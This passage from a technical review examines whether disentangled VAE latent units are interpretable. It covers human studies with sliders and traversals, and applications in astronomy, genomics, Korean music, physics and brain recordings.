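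On the synthetic data, completion rates rose with DCI-D, but the score did not fully predict difficulty. Both VAEs had a DCI-D of 0.40, yet people found the Sinelines one almost as easy as the true generator and the dSprites one nearly as hard as the autoencoder. The think-aloud sessions suggest this was because the Sinelines VAE had one unit for slope and another for height. In the dSprites VAE, two units each moved the shape diagonally, so people had to adjust both to move it straight to the right.

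#### What survives the correction for multiple tests

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.05/435, or about 0.00011.

The gap in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true generator passes this threshold on both synthetic data sets. The gaps between the VAE and each of the other two do not pass it. On dSprites, people also rated the autoencoder and the VAE significantly harder than the true generator.

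On digits, no difference in completion rate passes the significance threshold, including the one between the autoencoder and the partly labelled model (p = 0.0006). Those two models do differ in accumulated error, which was less than half as large for the partly labelled model.

The paper concludes that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier to understand on real data. For methods that use no labels, this rests mainly on the β-TCVAE, whose completion rate was 0.24 higher than the autoencoder's. The published means and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.01 for this difference, which would be decent evidence from a single planned test but is weak evidence when it is one of 435 tests. The β-TCVAE also had a lower median accumulated error than the autoencoder, but its average was no lower. Correcting for all 435 tests is harsh because many of them measure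 nearly the same thing, so the conclusion may well be right. But the study did not include β-VAE with β above 1, JointVAE or VQ-VAE.

### Why static pictures misled

Most papers use a printed latent traversal to show what a unit does. Ross and colleagues tested how well this works with the 60 participants who did not use sliders. Participants saw one example and had to say whether a certain unit's value was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. To help them, half were shown traversals with five rows of seven outputs, and the other half were shown eight examples each of low, medium and high values. The table shows the share of correct answers.

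| Data and type of picture | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| dSprites, grouped examples | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines, traversals | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Sinelines, grouped examples | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With traversals, the true generator did only slightly better than the autoencoder on dSprites. On Sinelines, the entangled autoencoder did better with both kinds of picture. None of these differences is statistically significant after the correction, but a useful test should have shown the entangled autoencoder far behind. People were also about equally confident in their answers for all three models, so their confidence did not indicate how well they understood a model.

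The think-aloud sessions pointed to several causes:

- **Matching without understanding.** Participants looked for the picture most like the example. One had begun to form hypotheses about what the units meant but found them irrelevant to the answer.
- **Questions that were too easy.** On Sinelines, the autoencoder's "high" and "low" outputs sometimes varied so little that anyone could match them.
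- **Questions that were too hard.** A shape rotated by nearly 360° looks like one that has hardly rotated, so "high" and "low" are almost indistinguishable. Phase has the same problem, and a change in frequency is invisible when the wave's amplitude is close to zero.

The online answers are consistent with the last point. For the true generator, people were right almost every time about shape, size and slope, but did little better than guessing on rotation and phase. The layout of the traversals also affected accuracy. People struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but made almost no mistakes on vertical position.

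These results are stronger evidence against the test than against traversals. Someone can know that a unit controls rotation and still be unable to say whether a given square has a high or low value. The test also did not ask people to name units, which is what readers of a paper usually do with a traversal. It does show that being able to use a row of pictures is poor evidence of understanding the model behind it. Before the main questions began, 29% of the people assigned to traversals failed practice questions about circles that varied only in radius and colour, compared with 9% of those who saw grouped examples.

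### The names people gave to units

In the think-aloud sessions on digits, participants could type a label next to each slider. Five people used each of the five-unit models. The table lists some of their labels ("ccw" means counterclockwise).

| Model | Unit | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Partly labelled | Digit unit | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Partly labelled | Continuous unit 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
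| β-TCVAE | Unit 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |
| β-TCVAE | Unit 3 | "diagonal", "rotate", "4-5-3" |
| β-TCVAE | Unit 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| Plain autoencoder | Unit 2 | "thickness" |
| Plain autoencoder | Unit 5 | none |

People mostly agreed on labels for the partly labelled model but often disagreed on those for the β-TCVAE. Several β-TCVAE labels list the digits that appeared as the slider moved, which is the failure Dupont saw when he tried β-VAE on MNIST. Two people independently described unit 5 as turning a 6 into a 7 or the reverse, so agreement on a label doesn't prove that a unit follows a single property.

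Three of the ten units in the β-TCVAE were inactive, and participants recognised these easily, giving them labels such as "nothing" or "ignore". Some of the active units also had a clear meaning. Three of the five people who used this version called one of them thickness, and three described another as tilt or rotation.

All ten participants found the partly labelled model more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and all of them mentioned being able to choose the digit. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from the one unit whose meaning came from a label. Eight participants also found its continuous units at least partly understandable, but nobody claimed to understand the model completely. When asked whether they understood what many of the units meant, participants who used the five-unit versions gave the partly labelled model an average of 3.6 out of 5 and the autoencoder 1.4.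 Those who used the ten-unit version of the partly labelled model gave it only 2.4.

When people understood the sliders, they chose one deliberately and knew which way to move it. With the autoencoder, they relied on watching the percentage, and one participant said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

### Limits of the study

The largest models had ten continuous units. Ross and colleagues expected that many tens or hundreds of sliders would overwhelm people, and doubted that anyone could understand a code with 100 units unless only a few units mattered at a time.

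On digits, they excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, partly to remove people who had not noticed that they could change the digit unit. They needed 156 participants to keep 105. For the ten-unit partly labelled model, 88% of people stayed in, compared with only 42% for the ten-unit autoencoder. Among those who stayed, the average completion rates were 0.71 and 0.35. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower these rates to about 0.62 and 0.15. The exclusions therefore probably made the autoencoder, the worst model, look better than it was, although some of the people removed may not have been trying.

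The measure of agreement was another weakness. For digits, it divided the number of white pixels the two images shared by the number that were white in either image. If a vertical stroke two pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, the two versions look almost identical but share only one column out of three, so their agreement is 33%. Eight of the ten think-aloud participants said the percentage did not match how similar the images looked.

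A more basic objection is that some models may be easier to search, not easier to understand. A model that produces blurry, similar images has fewer distinct outputs, so random slider movements should hit the target more often. Ross and colleagues accept that this may have had some effect. They reply that people did better with the partly labelled model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the partly labelled model reconstructed digits more accurately, which implies a larger range of outputs. On Sinelines, the true generator had the highest completion rate even though it reproduced every curve exactly.

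The Sinelines result is a strong answer to the objection, but not for every comparison. The objection applies most strongly to the comparison that supports unsupervised disentanglement, because the β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error of the digit models, at 25.4 compared with 15.5 for the autoencoder. The study also seems to have used only one trained network for each type of model, and Locatello and colleagues had found that the random seed alone can change disentanglement a great deal.

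### Later studies with people

Few later studies have asked people about the latent units of VAEs, and none seems to have repeated the comparison between entangled and disentangled units. In the largest, published later in 2021 as *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared β-VAE units with neurons in macaque monkeys and asked 300 people what the units meant. Participants saw traversals of 11 units, each applied to two faces, and chose from 16 properties, such as age, smiling and hair length, or "none of the above".

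On average, 32.1% of people chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear unit to 70.5% for the clearest, and exceeded 30% for six of the 11. So some units had a meaning that many people could name from a traversal, but for a typical unit about two thirds of participants chose a different label from the most popular one. Overlapping options such as "face shape" and "face length" may have lowered agreement, while Higgins and colleagues may have raised it by taking the units from models chosen for being well disentangled. They didn't show people any units from an ordinary VAE, so we can't tell from this result how much β helped.

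Two other studies used the reconstruction task to compare ways of displaying sliders. In both, the sliders controlled principal components of the internal code of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had 138 people reconstruct faces with between one and ten sliders. Some sliders had five preview images, which showed a traversal of the current face and updated after every change. The previews reduced the number of actions by an estimated 17%, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate, or that people found the sliders easier to interpret. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%. Dang and colleagues recommended showing at most three to five sliders, fewer than the ten units of a standard β-VAE, though they expected clearer units to be less demanding.

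*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface on 15 students, who reconstructed pictures of wild animals. The students were about as accurate with it as with preview sliders but took longer. They found it somewhat unclear what the controls did in either interface, particularly when one control changed several features or two controls had overlapping effects. Those complaints support the goal of one factor per unit, but the study did not test a model trained to achieve it.

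Recent work on VAEs themselves offers even less evidence. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, people rated 17 attempts to edit faces with instructions such as "add glasses". Their ratings measured whether the edits looked right, not whether anyone understood the units behind them.

Highlighting the pixels that affect a unit is an alternative to traversals but may be no clearer. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) applied this method to β-VAE and β-TCVAE but did not test it with human participants. One unit in a model trained on dSprites responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in another. On MNIST, raising β barely reduced the overlap between the regions that different units responded to.

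Published traversals may also make latent units look easier to interpret than they are. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, a study of eye scans, used an autoencoder to find patterns that people might not notice. Many of its traversals showed only diffuse changes in brightness that were hard to interpret biologically or clinically, and the researchers published only the interpretable ones.

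## What these models have found in scientific and musical data

Galaxy images and neural recordings don't come with a list of true factors, so scientists have to work out what a latent unit represents after training. They generally do this by comparing the unit with known properties of the data, or by changing the data and seeing how the unit responds (Wang, Tan and Gerstein, 2026, *Learning Disentangled Representations with Quantum Variational Autoencoders*).

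Evidence for a reading of a unit comes in three grades. The weakest is a name that someone gives the unit after looking at traversals or examples, because people can adjust a name to fit them. A match with labels or measurements that the model did not receive is stronger, though in a codebook with hundreds of entries a few will match almost any label by chance. The strongest is a prediction that follows from the reading and holds in new data, because the prediction can't be adjusted to fit the data.

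None of the studies below confirmed a prediction about what an individual unit or entry means. Two studies of faces came closest.

### Names given after looking at examples

Radio galaxies often have jets and lobes that reach far beyond the galaxy itself. Astronomers sort these galaxies into two Fanaroff–Riley types by the distance between the brightest regions on either side, which is less than half the source's total length in type I and more than half in type II. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Alphonse and Scaife (2026) trained a β-VAE with eight units on images from Radio Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project, without using these types.

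From traversals, Alphonse and Scaife concluded that the code captured orientation, the number of components, and the distance and difference in brightness between the lobes. Some units produced irregular or diffuse changes that might be noise or mixtures of factors. Astronomers can measure lobe distance and brightness directly, but Alphonse and Scaife did not compare the units with such measurements, so their interpretations remain unconfirmed.

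Some of the galaxies had type labels. On a two-dimensional map of the codes, the types overlapped and formed a gradient, and no single unit corresponded to type. This agrees with the view among astronomers that the types shade into each other, but it is weak evidence for that view. The KL term pulls all the codes towards one normal distribution, so it would tend to close the gap between two types even if they were separate.

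Alphonse and Scaife used the β-VAE mainly to produce altered versions of each image for training a second network. A simple classifier then used that network's features to tell the types apart. Adding the β-VAE's versions to the usual alterations, such as rotation and cropping, left accuracy at 84.6%. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when they removed rotation, and they infer that the β-VAE already covers differences in orientation. But removing rotation also seemed to help without the β-VAE, raising accuracy to 87.6%, so this result provides little evidence of what the units mean.

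The evidence is also thin for the codebook in *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing*. Chinda, Azumah and Venkateswara (2025) trained a VQ-VAE on about 100,000 short genetic sequences ("reads") from sewage, collected to monitor the virus that causes COVID-19. They divided each read into overlapping strings of six letters, and the encoder chose one of the codebook's 512 entries for each string. The decoder restored 99.52% of the strings in test reads, compared with 96.8% for a VAE with continuous units.

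That comparison is hard to interpret. Chinda and colleagues report posterior collapse in the VAE, meaning that its decoder ignored the code. But such a decoder could hardly restore 96.8% of a new read unless it also received the preceding strings. Their table also lists an accuracy for LoFreq, a conventional program for finding mutations, although they explain in the text that they did not measure one.

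The test reads used only 101 of the entries. Chinda and colleagues examined the strings assigned to the ten most common:

- Entry 1 mostly had strings rich in G and C, from regions that code for proteins.
- Entry 2 tended to have strings rich in A and T, from untranslated regions.
- Entries 3 to 5 seemed to mark transitions between coding and non-coding regions.
- Entries 6 to 10 covered more variable regions, including places in the spike protein gene that often mutate.

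They call this analysis preliminary, give no counts to support it and leave the comparison with known viral lineages to future work. The usage figures imply 960,000 choices in total, which is every position in the 6,400 test reads, including the padding added to bring short reads to the standard length. The most common entry, which accounts for 18% of these choices, may therefore partly represent padding.

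A further round of training gave tighter clusters of reads, which Chinda and colleagues suggest may correspond to viral variants. Their scores measure only how well separated the clusters are. The clusters could instead reflect where in the genome each read came from, because reads from different parts of the genome have little in common, while two variants usually differ by at most a few letters within one read.

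### Matches with known labels

Pansori is a Korean genre for a solo singer and a drummer. Much of its expression lies in slides, turns and vibrato that transcribing it into separate notes would lose. In *Pitch Contour Tokenization Using VQ-VAE and Its Application on Korean Traditional Music Analysis*, Ju, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a VQ-VAE with 256 codebook entries on about 280 hours of pansori recordings.

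Their design avoids one obstacle to reading image codebooks, which is that an entry's effect depends on its neighbours. The program cuts the singer's pitch curve into segments of 1.28 seconds, subtracts the median pitch and encodes each segment separately as a single entry. Each entry therefore decodes to one curve that a person can look at. The loss compares this curve with the original after finding the best small adjustments in timing and pitch, so a vibrato that starts slightly later can get the same entry.

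Ju and colleagues then used a separate collection of Korean music in which the ornaments were already labelled. They guessed each segment's ornament from its entry alone and scored the guesses by F1, which combines missed ornaments and false alarms, averaged over ornament types.

| Method | Singing only | Singing and instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters from a plain autoencoder | 0.324 | 0.284 |
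| VQ-VAE without adjustments | 0.319 | 0.266 |
| VQ-VAE with adjustments | 0.331 | 0.285 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.541 | 0.463 |

The VQ-VAE entries carry some information about ornaments, but hardly more than the autoencoder's clusters do. They may still be easier to read, because each of the six ornaments had a different most typical entry, whereas four of them shared the same most typical autoencoder cluster. The entries also depend on where the segments are cut. When Ju and colleagues moved the cuts by up to 0.6 seconds, only 46% of segments kept the same entry, though only 10% kept the same autoencoder cluster.

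Pansori's two main modes, Gyemyeonjo and Ujo, differ in scale and ornament. Ju and colleagues picked out the entries most strongly associated with each mode in 35 hours of expert-labelled recordings. Two entries for Gyemyeonjo showed an upper turn and a downward glide, both of which earlier studies describe as typical of that mode. Entry 54 showed a step down to the home note, which both modes share, but the entry occurred mostly in Ujo. A wide vibrato on the upper note distinguished it, a detail that a written score would omit.

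Picking the most one-sided of 256 entries will always turn up some that look characteristic of a mode. If entry 54 really is characteristic of Ujo, it should again occur mostly in Ujo in new recordings by other singers. Ju and colleagues did not test this.

In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) used labels to check the entries a classifier relies on. Their data were electrical signals from welding, vibrations from machine tools and heartbeats from electrocardiograms. A VQ-VAE or a similar discrete model turned every 25 time steps into one entry, and a classifier used the entries to decide, for example, whether a weld was satisfactory. Standard explanation methods then marked the entries that most influenced the decision.

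To test these explanations, Hahn and colleagues took the most influential run of up to three entries and looked for training examples with the same run in the same position. They scored each run by the share of those examples that belong to the same class. If 40 training welds contain the run and 36 of them are substandard, the score is 90%. On all three data sets, runs marked by LIME, a method that alters parts of the input and measures the effect, outscored randomly chosen runs by the widest margin.

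A high share shows that a run is typical of substandard welds, but not what went wrong. Hahn and colleagues did not name any entries and left expert review to future work. The match is also less surprising than the one in pansori, because their classifier had learned from the same labels.

Explanation methods tended to agree more when applied to discrete codes than to the raw signals. This may not require a learned codebook. SAX, an older method that rounds the average of each segment to one of a few fixed levels, had the highest agreement on two of the three data sets, though only by 0.01.

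#### Simulated experiments in physics

The closest matches come from simulations, where the researchers knew the true factors but did not give them to the model. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that physicists can run several experiments on the same object, and that each outcome may depend on only some of the object's properties. For example, the gravitational force on an object depends on its mass, and the force from an electric field depends on its charge.

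Their model, VAIR, learns which latent units it needs to predict each experiment. It has two encoders. One takes observations of the object and outputs the means μ, and the other takes only the choice of experiment and outputs the variances σ². If a unit is not needed for an experiment, the KL term pushes its variance up to 1, so the unit carries only noise.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved that units shared by several experiments must be separate from the rest if the code contains exactly what each outcome requires and nothing redundant. For example, if one experiment depends on mass m, another on charge q and a third on both, mass and charge must have separate units. Without the charge experiment, only mass is guaranteed its own unit, because a code with units for m and m + q would work equally well. The proof does not show that training reaches such a code, so they tested this numerically.

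In the first test, one experiment depended on factors 1 and 2, and another on factors 2, 3 and 4. Over 20 runs, VAIR separated the shared factor 2 almost completely. A VAE with a total correlation penalty and no information about the experiments did much worse, and so did VAEs that received this information in other ways. VAIR still partly mixed the remaining factors, which the theorem allows.

The second test used a charged particle, which either collided with a heavier object or moved through an electric field. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues expected the field experiment to need both mass and charge, but the two units encoded m and q/m. A field E accelerates the particle at qE/m, so a particle with mass 1 and charge 2 follows the same path as one with mass 2 and charge 4. One unit for q/m is therefore enough to predict the path, and isolating the charge would take a different experiment.

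They then added a magnetic field that the experimenter could not control. Each outcome now depended on both mass and charge, and when the field was strong, each unit mixed the two. A stray influence in a real laboratory could have the same effect.

The third test used simulated pairs of qubits, the basic building blocks of a quantum computer. VAIR used 15 units, one for each measurement it had to predict. Together, these measurements give a standard description of the pair's state. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues note that other measurements would have led to a different code, so the units' meaning depends partly on which measurements the researchers choose.

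### Predictions from brain activity

In the study where 300 people labelled β-VAE units, Higgins and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether single units match single neurons. They used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area, made while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They then used regression to predict each neuron's activity from all of a model's units. The alignment score was high if the prediction depended mostly on a single unit.

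β-VAE scored higher than a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, principal components, two networks trained to recognise faces and a hand-built model of faces. Its units did about as well as similarly small samples of the neurons themselves. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with a label-free disentanglement score, the heuristic by Duan and colleagues that favours stable results.

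Higgins and colleagues also used neurons' responses to reconstruct 62 faces they had kept out of the model's training. For each unit, they chose the neuron that matched it best, estimated the unit's value from that neuron's response to a new face, and passed the values to the decoder. Twelve neurons were enough with the β-VAE, compared with 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for the plain autoencoder. People rated the β-VAE's pictures about as highly as the VAE's and higher than the autoencoder's.

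This confirms that some units correspond to neurons. The units' names could still be wrong, because the reconstruction would work just as well if the unit people called "age" tracked something else.

Later work also weakens the claim about single neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reanalysed the data and found that combinations of several neurons tended to match β-VAE units better than single neurons did. Higgins and colleagues had found that mixing the neurons at random lowered alignment, but the reanalysis used combinations based on clusters of activity. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a study of how primates perceive motion, did not find that a larger β improved alignment. Network design mattered more, and one design aligned well even at β = 0.01.

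In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) applied the idea to brain scans of four people who had each seen about 8,000 faces. They used a FactorVAE with 24 units, trained on the celebrity photos in CelebA. The two researchers named 16 of the units by watching traversals, though two of the names rested on one person's judgement. The "smile" unit sometimes added sunglasses, probably because celebrities photographed in sunglasses tend to be smiling, which is another case of correlated factors.

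They divided the named units into eight that help to identify a person, such as hair and skin tone, and eight that do not, such as lighting and smiling. If the names are right, the first eight should be more useful for working out from a scan which face someone saw. On 20 test faces, those eight did almost as well as all 24 units, and the other eight named units did worst.

This is the closest any of these studies came to confirming a prediction based on the names. But it tests the names only as a group, because swapping "hair" and "skin tone" would not change the result. Each test face was also a single picture with its own lighting, so the task was to recognise a picture as much as a person. Disentanglement made the units easier to name, but an ordinary VAE predicted brain activity about equally well.

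### Code size and repeat runs

An interpretation of a model's code is more convincing if it still holds when the code size or the random seed changes. The seed can affect whether factors separate at all. The table shows how each study chose the code size and what it repeated.

| Study | Size of the code | Basis for the choice | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphonse and Scaife | 8 units | Balance between detail and readability | 10 seeds for the second network; none reported for the β-VAE |
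| Chinda and colleagues | 512 entries | Preliminary experiments | None reported |
| Ju and colleagues | 256 entries | No reason given | None reported |
| Hahn and colleagues | One entry per 25 time steps | Balance between fine detail and recognisable patterns | 5 seeds for the classifiers |
| Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | 6 units in the first test, 2 for the particle | Known number of factors, with two spare units in the first test | 20 runs of the first test |
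| Higgins and colleagues | 50 units, many of them unused | Left to training, at 40 values of β | 10 seeds for each β |
| Soulos and Isik | 24 units | Best label-free score among four sizes | 10 seeds per setting |

Only the two face studies trained the autoencoder more than once on real data, and both used the repeated runs mainly to select good models. Higgins and colleagues kept 51 of their 400 β-VAEs, while Soulos and Isik kept one of 480 models and named only its units. Higgins and colleagues do report that well-disentangled models learned roughly the same units, and they showed people matching units from two of these models.

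Alphonse and Scaife also had to choose β without labels. They inspected the images and plotted the KL term and the units' average log-variance against β, then chose 2.3, near where the curves crossed. The KL term can't be negative, and the log-variance is normally below zero, so the curves can cross at a useful β only if the plot flips or rescales one of them. The crossing point then depends on the scaling as well as the data.

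Codebook size matters in the same way as JointVAE's number of categories. With fewer entries, the pansori model might have used entry 54 for the downward step both with and without vibrato, and the entry's link with Ujo would have disappeared.
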